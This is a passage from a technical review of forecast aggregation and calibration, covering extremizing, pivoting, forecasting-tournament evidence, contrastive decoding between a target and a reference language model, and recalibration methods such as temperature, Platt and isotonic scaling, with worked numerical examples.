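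Pushing a forecast away from the base rate can give a very different answer from pushing it away from 50%. Suppose the base rate of rain is 0.20 and two forecasters with independent clues both say 0.30. Each clue has raised the odds of rain from 0.25 to about 0.43, a factor of 1.71. Applying that factor twice gives odds of 0.73, or a probability of 0.42. Pushing equally hard away from 50%, by doubling the log-odds, gives a probability of 0.16, which is below the base rate even though both clues were evidence for rain.

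Lichtendahl and colleagues also measure extremizing relative to the prior, and note that several leading methods, including those of Ranjan and Gneiting and of Baron and colleagues, either assume a prior of 1/2 or omit the prior. This does little harm when answers are evenly split, but many practical forecasts concern rare events such as loan defaults, whose prior is well below 1/2.

### When to pull an average back

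The opposite correction, *anti-extremizing*, is sometimes right. Lichtendahl and colleagues use Bayes' rule to derive when each correction applies. They separate the prior, which everyone knows, from each expert's private information and from information that all the experts share but the person combining their forecasts lacks. Every expert's forecast gives some weight to the prior, but the combined forecast should count it only once, so removing the excess pushes the average outward. The experts' shared information is also counted more than once, and correcting for that can pull the average back.

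This is easy to check by hand in one of their models. Two experts estimate the probability that a new loan will default, and before seeing any data they consider every default rate equally likely. An expert who has seen d defaults among n loans then gives the next loan a default probability of (d + 1) / (n + 2). Each expert has seen two loans. One says 3/4, so both of that expert's loans defaulted, and the other says 1/2, so one of the two did. The average of their forecasts is 0.625.

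If the experts saw four different loans, then three of the four defaulted and the right forecast is 4/6, or about 0.667. This is further from the prior of 1/2 than the average is, so extremizing is correct. Now suppose both experts saw one of the loans. That loan must have defaulted, because both of the first expert's loans did, so the second expert's other loan did not. Two of the three loans defaulted, so the right forecast is 3/5. The average was too high because it counted the shared default twice.

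Shared information doesn't always reverse the correction. If both experts say 3/4, the right forecast is 0.833 when they saw four separate loans and 0.80 when one loan was common to both. Both forecasts are above the average of 0.75, but the push is smaller when a loan is shared. In a more general version of the model, with interchangeable experts, the size of the push again depends on the fraction γ, with the correlation between the experts' evidence replacing λ. The prior's weight is 1 − γ, which is negative whenever that evidence is less than perfectly correlated.

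An average can be too far from the prior even if the experts share no evidence. For example, if the evidence is normally distributed and the prior is 0.19, forecasts of 0.36 and 0.10 average 0.23, but the best combined forecast is about 0.21. The two differ because equal changes in probability do not represent equal amounts of evidence, especially when the prior is far from 1/2.

### Asking forecasters what others will say

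All of these corrections need some idea of how much information the forecasters share. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) get it with a method they call *pivoting*, which asks each person for their own estimate and a guess at the average estimate that everyone else will give. People base the guess mostly on what they think others know too, so the average guess lies closer to the shared information than the average estimate does. The gap between the two averages then shows which way to push the average estimate.

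Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, sets out the algebra. Everyone in a large crowd has shared evidence that suggests the value s, while the true value is θ. A fraction p of the crowd also has private evidence, to which they give a weight of w. Across a large crowd the errors in the private evidence cancel, so the average estimate is

f = s + pw (θ − s).

People with private evidence expect the others' private evidence to resemble their own, but only after discounting it by w again, and they know that only a fraction p have any. The average guess about others is therefore

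g = s + (pw)² (θ − s).

Solving for the true value gives

θ = f + (f − g) / (pw).

Suppose people are estimating how often a bent coin lands heads. The flips they have all seen came up heads 60% of the time, the true figure is 80%, and pw is 0.5. The average estimate is then 70%, and the average guess of what others will estimate is 65%. Dividing the 5-point gap by 0.5 gives 10 points, which is how far the average estimate falls below the true figure.

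The person combining the estimates doesn't know pw. Palley and Soll's *minimal pivot* sets it to 1, the highest possible value, which gives the smallest push the formula allows, f + (f − g), or 75% in the example. Rilling's *neutral pivot* doubles the push to f + 2(f − g), which gives 80%. Rilling proves that 2 is the largest multiple that never does worse than the simple average in expected squared error, whatever p and w are. This is because a push of ψ(f − g) multiplies the simple average's error by 1 − ψpw, which stays between −1 and 1 for every possible pw only if ψ is between 0 and 2.

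Rilling compared the methods on data from twelve experiments in which people estimated calories in pictured meals, grocery prices and the bias of coins, predicted basketball results, and answered trivia questions. The neutral pivot had a lower error than the simple average in all twelve experiments and the lowest error of the seven methods in eight of them. For calories, the root mean squared error fell from 419 with the simple average to 399 with the minimal pivot and 382 with the neutral one. For the first round of a basketball tournament, it fell only from 0.434 to 0.431 with either pivot.

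Rilling also used the known answers to calculate which multiple would have been best for each experiment. It was above 1 in all twelve, above 2 in nine and above 5 in six, so even the neutral pivot was usually too cautious. The best multiple also varied so widely that it would be hard to choose in advance.

Pivoting works less well for probabilities near 0 or 1. In Palley and Soll's coin experiments, the minimal pivot reduced error most for coins close to fair and less for coins that nearly always landed the same way. Pivoting in probability can also produce values below 0 or above 1. For example, an average of 0.95 and an average guess of 0.88 give a neutral pivot of 1.09. Rilling cut such values back to 1, which would risk an infinite log score.

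### A guarantee for the worst case

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, ask what can be guaranteed when the person combining the forecasts knows almost nothing about how the experts' information fits together. Nothing can be guaranteed without some restriction on that information. Suppose two experts each see a private random bit, 0 or 1, and the question is whether the bits differ. Either bit alone gives no information about the answer, so both experts always forecast 1/2. The two bits together settle the question, but no formula can recover the answer from two forecasts of 1/2.

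They therefore assume that the experts' evidence has diminishing returns, a condition they call *projective substitutes*. Roughly, once one expert's evidence is public, any group of experts can predict another group's view at least as well as before. They score each method by the share of the possible improvement over the prior that it achieves, measured in squared error. Someone who knows all the evidence would score 1. These are the guaranteed minimum scores.

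| Number of experts | One expert at random | Average | Average pushed away from a known prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.760 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.520 | 0.596 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.336 | 0.412 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.248 | 0.314 |

For two experts, they prove that no method can guarantee more than 0.706 without the prior or more than 0.760 with it. For larger groups, no method that ignores the prior can guarantee much more than averaging does. This strengthens the case for choosing the pivot carefully, because the guaranteed benefit of extremizing depends on knowing which point to push forecasts away from.

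The push in these results multiplies the average's distance from the prior by a fixed factor, which approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. Any fixed factor is a compromise, because the ideal factor is large if the experts' evidence is independent and 1 if they all have the same evidence. A factor of 1.73 applied to several copies of one calibrated forecast would lose 54% of that forecast's improvement over the prior. A factor that improves the worst-case guarantee can therefore still give a much worse result in a particular case. Forecasts sampled from one language model are probably close to copies, since they come from the same training and prompt.

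### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

Much of the evidence on human forecasts comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011. Each year the tournament included 100 to 150 questions about world events, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by a given date. The Good Judgment Project, the clear winner, recruited thousands of volunteers and scored their forecasts with the Brier score.

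*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a method that averages forecasts' log-odds and multiplies the result by a constant, its only parameter. On forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, the method was more accurate than several widely used alternatives. Even before the multiplication, averaging log-odds gives a more extreme forecast than averaging probabilities when forecasters agree on the direction but not on the strength. For example, averaging forecasts of 0.99 and 0.80 gives 0.895, while averaging their log-odds gives 0.952.

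Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar tested the model of overlapping evidence separately on the tournament's *superforecasters*, the top 1% from the previous year. They used forecasts by 44 superforecasters on 123 events, 23 of which happened, with an average of about 24 forecasts per event. They estimated δ and λ for each event from the forecasts alone.

| Method | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution |
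|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.132 | 0.026 | 0.045 |
| Average log-odds | 0.128 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Average on the probit scale | 0.128 | 0.023 | 0.047 |
| Overlapping-evidence model | 0.123 | 0.020 | 0.049 |

Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.152. The model improved on that by 0.029, almost 50% more than the simple average's 0.020. Extremizing made the forecasts better calibrated and better at separating events that happened from those that didn't. But 123 events is a small sample, and the choice of pivot may have helped by luck. The model pushes forecasts away from 1/2, and only 19% of the events happened, so it pushed any average between 0.19 and 0.50 towards the base rate. Part of the gain in calibration may come from this rather than from pooled evidence.

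Extremizing helps some groups much more than others. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar report that averages of superforecaster teams often needed little or no extremizing, and that forecasters who rated their own expertise higher also seemed to need less. Both findings fit the theory, since team members discuss the questions and end up with nearly the same evidence. Lichtendahl and colleagues cite Tetlock and Gardner (2015), who similarly found that extremizing did not help much when teams were good at sharing information.

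### Where extremizing made forecasts worse

Lichtendahl and colleagues tested several methods on machine forecasts instead of human ones. They used two datasets: 1,056,724 home loans that the US mortgage company Fannie Mae acquired in 2007, of which 8.5% defaulted, and 72,983 used cars, of which 12.3% were defective. They trained three standard models on each dataset (a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence), combined the models' forecasts in various ways, and scored the results on cases held out from training. The table gives the log scores (lower is better).

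| Method | Loans | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost alone | 0.2337 | 0.2946 |
| Simple average | 0.2347 | 0.2966 |
| Average with fitted weights | 0.2330 | 0.2932 |
| The same weighted average, extremized | 0.2359 | 0.2953 |
| Logit method | 0.2329 | 0.2928 |
| Bayesian ensemble | 0.2327 | 0.2925 |

The fourth row uses Ranjan and Gneiting's extremizing method, which passes the weighted average through an S-shaped curve. It made the log score worse on both datasets, and for loans it scored worse than even the simple average. The models' ability to rank risky cases above safe ones stayed the same to four decimal places (0.8229 for loans). The method therefore harmed only the confidence of the forecasts, which a test of ranking alone would have missed.

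In Lichtendahl and colleagues' model, an S-shaped correction is appropriate when the experts' evidence is negatively correlated. This is rare, and particularly unlikely for three models trained on the same records, which may explain why the S-shaped curve did poorly. Lichtendahl and colleagues' own ensemble moved the average away from the base rate on about 80% of cases in each dataset and toward it on the rest. It beat the logit method only slightly, and they chose one of its settings to minimise the error on the held-out cases, so this is weak evidence that one is better than the other. The S-shaped curve's poor result doesn't depend on that choice.

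Extremizing can also lead to overfitting. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, objects that the strength of the push is an extra free parameter. Someone who chooses it after seeing the outcomes will nearly always find a value that improves the score, whether or not it would help with new questions. Rilling's best multiples ranged from just above 1 to more than 5, which suggests that a value fitted to one set of questions may be badly wrong for another.

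The most serious limitation is the assumption that the individual forecasters are calibrated. Suppose two forecasters each have an independent clue that justifies a probability of 0.70, starting from even odds, so that the two clues together justify 0.845. If both forecasters are overconfident and say 0.845, their average is already correct. Doubling its log-odds, which would have been right for calibrated forecasters, raises it to 0.967. The individuals' overconfidence can cancel out the underconfidence that averaging introduces, and pushing the average outward then makes it overconfident. This matters for language models because those tuned on rewards are often already overconfident.

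One way to address the problem is to correct each forecaster's judgements before combining them. Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, compared recalibrating before averaging with recalibrating afterwards, using both probabilities and log-odds. Among the simpler methods, recalibrating each person's judgements before averaging the log-odds worked best. It improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging and gave better forecasts on 86% of the problems. A more elaborate version, which also modelled differences between forecasters, raised the improvement to 28.2% but beat simple averaging on 85% of the problems.

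## The view that a contrast between models supplies missing confidence

The best case for amplification is that it is a form of extremizing. Rearranging the amplification formula gives

log-odds after amplification = reference's log-odds + (1 + α) × (target's log-odds − reference's log-odds).

Amplification multiplies the target's distance from the reference by 1 + α, so it is a form of extremizing with the reference's probability as the pivot. If the reference gives an answer a probability of 0.20 and the target gives it 0.30, amplification at α = 1 gives 0.42. The rain example in the previous section used the same numbers, with a base rate of 0.20 and two forecasters who both said 0.30.

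With two possible answers, ordinary sharpening always pushes probabilities away from 50%. A reference model replaces that fixed pivot with a different one for each question, which is attractive because most questions people ask an assistant have no obvious base rate to use as the pivot.

But amplification starts from a single target model, so it has no averaging to undo. Lichtendahl and colleagues cite a condition from Dawid and colleagues (1995) that someone who hears from only one calibrated expert should adopt that expert's forecast unchanged. Amplification can therefore improve calibration only if the target underuses its evidence and the difference between the models points towards the underused evidence.

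### Do models underuse what they know?

Some evidence suggests that language models understate their confidence. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which language models search the news and forecast world events. They report that the models hedge towards 50%, for example by saying 0.6 when the evidence supports about 0.85, which they suspect comes from training on human feedback. To correct this, they multiply each forecast's log-odds by √3, or about 1.73. On 498 questions, this improved the Brier score of an average of ten forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The best multiplier for the full system, chosen with hindsight, was 2.27.

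The factor of √3 comes from Neyman and Roughgarden, who apply it to an average's distance from a known prior, measured in probability. Alur and colleagues instead apply it to log-odds, with 50% as the pivot. In their example, the factor corrects only a small part of the hedging. It raises 0.6 to 0.67, and reaching 0.85 would take a factor of about 4.3.

More importantly, Alur and colleagues corrected an average, so their result doesn't show that any single forecast was too close to 0.5. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains how averaging can produce the same pattern. Because probabilities can't go beyond 0 or 1, random errors push an average towards 0.5. Suppose the evidence justifies 0.90, and one forecast is 1.5 too high in log-odds while another is 1.5 too low. The forecasts are then 0.976 and 0.668, and their average is 0.82. Human forecasts show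 a similar effect. When Alur and colleagues applied the same correction to the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, the best multiplier was 1.72.

The correction failed on what appear to be single forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) multiplied the log-odds of forecasts from GPT-5.1, which also had access to news, by √3. This worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. James–Stein shrinkage, which pulls estimates towards a common value, improved it by 0.9%. The theory of extremizing would predict this for single forecasts that were not underconfident, although the two studies also used different systems and questions.

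Neither study used a reference model. Even if both had found underconfidence, this would have supported only sharpening, which needs just one model and one number.

### Does the difference point to neglected evidence?

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, examined the direction of the difference between target and reference predictions in models that answer questions about images. These models sometimes report objects that aren't there. In visual contrastive decoding, the target receives the real image, and the reference is the same model given a noisy version. The noise is meant to make the reference rely on learned patterns about what pictures usually contain, so subtracting its prediction should leave what the target drew from the image itself.

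LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered 9,000 questions about whether an object was in a picture. The difference raised the log-odds of "Yes" by an average of 3.32 when "Yes" was wrong and by 3.60 when it was right, although the method was intended to lower them when the object was absent. It pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards "Yes". At the median margin of 3.16, an answer has a probability of 0.96, and adding 3.3 raises this to 0.998, but only about 93% of the model's "Yes" answers were right.

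The target's internal state contained evidence that its answers didn't reflect. From the eighth layer onwards, a simple classifier could use that state to tell whether the object was present. But the reference's internal state contained much of the same information, so most of it cancelled in the subtraction. Adding the same constant to the log-odds of "Yes" on every question gave 86.86% accuracy, higher than any of the three contrastive methods tested and the 85.49% of ordinary greedy decoding. Bendre and colleagues chose the constant by its accuracy on the same questions, which slightly inflates that figure, but a constant contains no information about any particular image.

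Results for models that process audio are more encouraging. *Does Location Matter?* (2026) tested a contrast designed to remove a model's reliance on language patterns. Amplification at α = 1 raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points for Qwen2-Audio, which was right on only 57.1% of the claims tested. It corrected 40.7% of the wrong claims but spoiled 11.1% of the right ones. The same contrast changed nothing for Audio Flamingo 3, which was already right 93.0% of the time and relied very little on language patterns. Even for Qwen2-Audio, the size of the difference was not a statistically significant predictor of which claims were wrong.

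Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* that the benefit depends on which errors a model makes. Contrastive decoding reliably corrected false claims that there was no audio and guesses made under uncertainty, but did little for confident false statements and faulty reasoning. They traced this to the reference, whose output was full of hesitation. Subtracting that output made the target less likely to hesitate, which helps if the target has enough information from the audio to answer. For models that made few errors of the first two kinds, the gains were marginal or negative.

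### Extrapolating to a larger model

When the two models differ in size, there is a more ambitious argument. Chang and colleagues prove that contrastive decoding predicts the output of a larger model that nobody has built, provided that each token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size. Two models are then enough to fix the line for each token, and amplification follows it beyond the target. The hypothetical model's size is

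target's size × (target's size / reference's size)^α.

Chang and colleagues used a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters as the target and one with 70 million as the reference. The table shows the size the formula implies at several of the reference temperatures T they tried, where α = 1/(T − 1).

| Reference temperature, T | α | Size of the hypothetical model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 billion |
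| 4 | 0.33 | 32 billion |
| 2 | 1 | 680 billion |
| 4/3 | 3 | 6.6 quadrillion |

If the assumption held, the standard formula would return the hypothetical larger model's probabilities exactly, while the discounted version would flatten them with a temperature of 1 + α. The extra confidence would be justified if the larger model were calibrated, because its predictions would be more accurate.

The theorem explains several practical findings. A bigger size gap between the models tends to work better because it shows the trend over a longer range. The models should also come from the same family, or the difference will reflect their training data as well as their size. Chang and colleagues give the example of a reference model that mentions Biden, relative to Trump, much more often than the target model does. Amplification would then favour "Trump", even in a sentence about who was president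 after the 2020 election.

But the linear assumption conflicts with calibration. At α = 1, the theorem implies that the hypothetical model would give answer A a probability of 0.914 on every question where the reference gives it 0.60 and the target gives it 0.80. If the target is calibrated and the reference adds no information, A is right on 80% of these questions. A calibrated larger model could then go higher on some questions and lower on others as it learns more, but its average for A must be 0.80, so it can't give 0.914 every time. The trend can hold on every question only if the target is underconfident in the direction of the difference, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

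The probability of the right answer tends to rise as models grow, which makes a linear trend seem plausible. But a decoding program isn't given the right answer, and larger models aren't always better. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the 13-billion-parameter OPT model assigned correct answers a lower probability than the 6.7-billion-parameter one did on four of the five commonsense datasets.

### Obvious blindness

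The linear assumption fails most clearly when a question is easy. In an example from Chang and colleagues, the clues point to bees. Both the target and the tiny reference model find that answer, but the target has learned that "Invertebrates" is another possibility. Contrastive decoding then ranks "Invertebrates" first, although many invertebrates can't fly and so don't fit the clues. The researchers call this tendency *obvious blindness*.

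Suppose both models give "Bees" a probability of 0.60, while "Invertebrates" gets 0.08 from the target and 0.004 from the reference. The odds of "Bees" over "Invertebrates" are then 7.5 to 1 in the target and 150 to 1 in the reference. Amplifying the difference at α = 1 changes the odds to 7.5 × (7.5 / 150), or 0.375 to 1, so "Invertebrates" gets 73% of the probability that the two answers share. The usual plausibility mask doesn't remove "Invertebrates", because 0.08 is more than a tenth of 0.60.

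The small model gives "Invertebrates" a very low logit because the word is rare. The logit rises steeply as models get larger, and linear extrapolation continues this rise at the same rate, although the actual increase would level off. The logit for "Bees" has little room to rise. Obvious blindness therefore makes the model underconfident in common answers and overconfident in unusual ones.

The severity of this problem depends on the version of the formula. Chang and colleagues looked at the probability of each successive word in "President of the United States Joe Biden", a phrase the small model can also complete. With the bare difference (T = 1), the probabilities were close to zero at every position, and at T = 2 they were still well below those of the actual models. The standard formula lowers probabilities less when both models already give the answer a high probability. If the target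 model gives a word a probability of 0.98, with only one alternative, and the reference model gives it 0.99, amplification at α = 1 lowers it only to 0.96.

Their proposed fix, *asymptotic probability decoding*, replaces the straight line with an exponential curve that approaches a limit as model size increases. It fits this curve to each token's probability, using models of intermediate sizes as well. Suppose a token's probability is 0.50, 0.70 and 0.80 in three models whose sizes grow by a constant factor. The increases are 0.20 and 0.10, and if they keep halving, the limit is 0.90. Amplification at α = 1 from the first and last models would exceed that limit, giving 0.94 for a model of finite size where the curve gives only 0.875.

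Running every model at each token would be slow, so Chang and colleagues fine-tune the small reference model, using only 1.6% of Wikipedia's text, so that subtracting its logits approximates the probabilities at the limit. This method made generated text more factual than contrastive decoding did, and a version that fitted the curves to logits instead of probabilities did worse. On question answering with Pythia models, the method usually gave correct answers more probability than contrastive decoding did, but results with OPT and Qwen were mixed.

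In one comparison by Chang and colleagues, a version of the method that fitted the curves during generation, without fine-tuning the reference, sometimes ranked the correct answers higher while giving them less probability. They suggest that noise in the fitted curves distorts the probabilities even where it doesn't change the ranking. They are also unsure whether such curves would fit models that have had instruction tuning or training on human feedback, as most assistants have.

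### When two models share their errors

Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, offer an explanation of contrastive decoding that doesn't need a trend in size. They compare each model's logits with those of an ideal model. The target's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of ε, while the reference makes errors k times as large. Writing α for their contrast weight λ, the error after amplification is

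(1 + α) × target's error − α × reference's error.

If the two models make the same mistakes, subtraction cancels part of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, subtraction adds the reference's errors to an enlarged copy of the target's. For a correlation of ρ between the errors, the error variance changes by a factor of

(1 + α)² + α²k² − 2ρα(1 + α)k.

With α = 0.5 and k = 1.5, this is 2.25 + 0.5625 − 2.25ρ. Perfectly correlated errors reduce the variance to 0.56 times its original value, and independent errors increase it to 2.81 times. (Tao and colleagues call the best case, (1 − α(k − 1))ε, a variance, but it is a standard deviation. Here it is 0.75ε, and squaring 0.75 gives 0.56.) The table also shows the factor for a stronger contrast.

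| Correlation between errors | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 1.01 | 1.45 |
| 0.67 | 1.31 | 2.25 |
| 0 | 2.81 | 6.25 |

Amplification helps only when the correlation is above about 0.81 at α = 0.5, or about 0.88 at α = 1. However weak the contrast, the correlation must be above 1/k, which is 0.67 here.

This threshold connects the analysis to the argument about double counting. Suppose the reference is worse than the target only because it adds unrelated errors to the target's own. The correlation is then exactly 1/k, and every positive α increases the variance. At the opposite extreme, if Chang and colleagues' linear trend leads to the ideal model, the reference's errors are exact multiples of the target's and the correlation is 1. Amplification therefore helps only if the reference exaggerates the target's mistakes, and being a worse model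 isn't enough.

Tao and colleagues tested which reference works best, though they did not measure the correlation. They fine-tuned four small models on Chinese law, mathematics and logic problems, then created each target by pushing the model's weights further in the direction that training had moved them. The best reference was the fully fine-tuned model, which is the closest to the target. Using a version from halfway through training added little. With the model from before fine-tuning as the reference, accuracy often fell below that of ordinary fine-tuning, especially in mathematics. These results fit their theory and are a reason for caution about methods that contrast a tuned model with its starting point.

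### How larger errors become overconfidence

Errors in tokens' logits can harm calibration even if they average zero. A model's confidence usually means its confidence in the answer it ranks first, and an answer is more likely to rank first if errors have made its logit too high.

Suppose an ideal model would be undecided between two answers, and the target's log-odds have a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The error alone then determines which answer the target prefers. The target's average confidence in that answer is about 0.67, but it is right only half the time. Amplification at α = 0.5, with k = 1.5, raises the average confidence to 0.75 if the two models' errors are independent and lowers it to 0.64 if they are perfectly correlated. Accuracy stays at 50% in both cases, so amplification changes only how overconfident the target is.

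Random error therefore pulls an average of many forecasts towards 50%, which extremizing can correct. Random error also makes a single model overconfident in its first choice, and extremizing makes that overconfidence worse.

Some errors, however, do not average to zero. Reward training can inflate confidence on most questions at once. Amplification multiplies this inflation if the reference doesn't share it, and leaves it unchanged if both models have the same inflation. At α = 1, amplification would remove it only if the reference's inflation were twice the target's.

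## The view that the distortion can be corrected afterwards

An inflated probability does little harm if someone corrects it before anyone relies on it. On the third view, an amplified probability is therefore a score that still has to be converted into a probability. If answers with an amplified probability of 0.914 are right 80% of the time, the program can report 0.80 instead.

*Task-Aware Calibration* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal conversion, which replaces each prediction with the actual frequencies of the outcomes across all the questions on which the model makes that prediction. Nobody has enough labelled answers to do this for every possible prediction, so practical methods assume that the correction has a simple form.

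### Three ways to rescale a probability

The standard methods all need a *calibration set*, a collection of questions with the model's answers, their probabilities and whether each answer was right. For an amplified model, the answers must come from the same pair of models at the same α, because changing either the pair or α would change the probabilities.

*Temperature scaling* divides every log-odds by a single number, the temperature, chosen to give the best log score on the calibration set. If the reference is uniform, amplification multiplies the log-odds by 1 + α, so a temperature of 1 + α undoes it exactly. If the target gives 0.80 and the reference 0.60 on every question, and amplification raises the probability to 0.914, a temperature of 1.71 brings it back to 0.80.

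*Platt scaling* also adds a constant:

corrected log-odds = a × amplified log-odds + b.

Platt scaling's constant, b, matters when the reference's probability, the pivot, isn't 50%. In the earlier document example, the reference gave answer A a probability of 0.70 on every question, and amplification moved the target's 0.90 and 0.50 to 0.972 and 0.30. Platt scaling with a = 0.5 and b = 0.42 restores both exactly. Temperature scaling can't, because raising 0.30 to 0.50 would also lower 0.972 to 0.50. The best single temperature, about 1.84, gives 0.873 and 0.387.

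*Isotonic regression* assumes only that answers with higher scores are at least as likely to be right. Suppose a calibration set has 100 answers at each of four amplified probabilities, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, of which 60, 72, 68 and 85 are right. The third group has a higher score than the second but fewer right answers, so the method merges the two and assigns both their combined frequency, 0.70. The corrected values are 0.60, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.85. With real data, the method starts from individual answers and merges neighbours until the frequency never falls as the score rises.

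Temperature scaling fits one number and Platt scaling two, so both can work with fairly little data. Isotonic regression can fit almost any rising correction curve, but it needs more data to do so reliably. If every answer in its top group is right, it assigns that group a probability of 1, and the log score becomes infinite if a later answer in that group is wrong.

Longer replies need an extra step, because the possible texts are endless and many mean the same thing. Tomov and colleagues convert each reply into one of a short list of outcomes, such as a rating from 1 to 5. They sample replies to estimate the model's distribution over these outcomes, then recalibrate it.

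### How well rescaling works

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. It ranked the methods by how much each improved the Brier score. For questions with two possible outcomes, the best three on average were Platt scaling and two close relatives that allow a slightly more flexible curve. Isotonic regression did worse than a smoothed version that joins its steps with sloping lines.

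The benefit of correction depended on how miscalibrated the original model was. On image tasks with two outcomes, more than 80% of the correction methods did better than the uncorrected probabilities. On older models for tabular data, about half of the methods did worse, and none consistently improved on the uncorrected probabilities.

Berta and colleagues did not test language models, and studies that did disagree about which method is best. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) covers mathematical questions and found that isotonic regression often reduced ECE the most. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) applied the methods to confidence that small models stated in words. It fitted each method on half of the labelled answers and measured ECE on the other half.

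| Model and question set | Uncorrected | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 |

Temperature scaling did badly on three of the four, probably because it can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it. If a model is right on 20% of questions but always states a confidence above 50%, even an infinite temperature only lowers its confidence to 50%, which is still 30 points too high. The same limit would affect an amplified model that strongly favours answers that are usually wrong.

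A low ECE doesn't show that the corrected confidence is useful. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found that Platt scaling often cut calibration error from above 0.40 to below 0.03, but also squeezed the confidences into a narrow range near the overall frequency of correct answers. The paper recommends temperature scaling instead because it preserves the ranking of the answers. However, Platt scaling also preserves the ranking when its slope a is positive, and *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a positive slope in all 22 of its model-task combinations. A narrow range after Platt scaling therefore suggests that the original confidence contained little information about which answers were right.

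### Two questions that rescaling cannot tell apart

Rescaling can restore calibration but not information that amplification has removed. On one kind of question, the target gives its answer a probability of 0.80 and the reference gives it 0.60. On another kind, the target gives 0.90 and the reference about 0.884. Amplification at α = 1 raises the probability of both answers to 0.914. Any correction that uses only the amplified probability must therefore give both answers the same value.

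If there are 1,000 questions of each kind and the target is calibrated, 800 answers of the first kind and 900 of the second are right. The best correction therefore assigns 0.85 to all 2,000 answers.

| | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 0.80 or 0.90 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.413 |
| Amplified, α = 1 | 0.914 | 0.064 | 0.132 | 0.445 |
| Amplified, then rescaled | 0.85 | 0 | 0.128 | 0.423 |

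Rescaling brings ECE back to zero and removes roughly two thirds of the damage to the other two scores. The remaining damage is lost resolution. Someone with time to check 1,000 of the answers could find 200 errors by using the target's confidence to pick the less reliable half, but would find only about 150 with the rescaled confidence, because it doesn't distinguish the two halves and they would have to pick at random.

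Berta and colleagues state the general rule that rescaling can never improve a model's ability to separate cases with different frequencies. It is certain to preserve that ability only if different inputs always give different outputs. Temperature and Platt scaling meet this condition as long as they don't flatten everything to one value, but isotonic regression doesn't, because it can give different inputs the same output. In the example, amplification had already merged the two kinds of question, so no rescaling method could have separated them.

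Amplification can also put answers in the wrong order. If the reference's probability on the second kind of question were 0.90 instead of 0.884, the amplified probability would be 0.90. Answers that are right 90% of the time would then rank below answers that are right 80% of the time. Temperature scaling would keep this order, and isotonic regression would merge the two groups.

All of this assumes that the target is calibrated and the reference adds no information. If the reference reveals some of the target's mistakes, the amplified probabilities may separate right from wrong answers better than the target's own, and rescaling would keep that gain.

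### Using the reference's probability as well

With the reference's probability, anyone can undo the amplification exactly:

target's log-odds = (amplified log-odds + α × reference's log-odds) / (1 + α).

For the two kinds of question above, this gives 0.80 and 0.90 again. The program that runs the amplification doesn't need the formula, because it already computes both models' probabilities. It can use the amplified probabilities to choose an answer and report the target's probability as the confidence in that answer.

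This works even when amplification changes the answer. Suppose the target gives A a probability of 0.80 and the reference gives it 0.95. At α = 1, amplification raises B's probability to 0.54, so B becomes the answer. If the target is calibrated and the reference adds no information, B is right 20% of the time, as the target's probability implies. Reporting the target's probability would show that amplification had chosen the worse answer.

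If the target isn't calibrated, a program can fit a correction that uses both models:

corrected log-odds = a × target's log-odds + c × reference's log-odds + b.

Amplification is the special case with a = 1 + α, c = −α and b = 0. Fitting the weights to labelled answers would show which of the first two views is right for a given pair of models and set of questions. The best value of c is zero if the target already uses its evidence correctly, and positive if it has moved too far from the reference. It is negative if the target has moved too little, in which case some amplification is justified.

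With two answers, the plausibility mask turns every target probability above about 0.909 into exactly 1. This limits any correction based only on the amplified output, because neither rescaling nor the formula for undoing amplification can then distinguish a target probability of 0.92 from one of 0.99. The program therefore has to save the target's probabilities before it applies the mask.

### Correcting a tuned model with its base model

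Labelled answers are expensive in fields such as medicine, where only experts can say which answers are right. Because base models are often better calibrated than the assistants that developers make from them, some researchers use the base model's confidence in place of labels.

Luo and colleagues choose the tuned model's temperature so that its probabilities match the base model's as closely as possible on unlabelled questions. They use only questions on which both models choose the same answer. The other questions would push the temperature too high, because the base model's confidence on them understates the tuned model's accuracy. On a question with four options, the best-fitting temperature is infinite if the base model gives the tuned model's choice a probability below 0.25.

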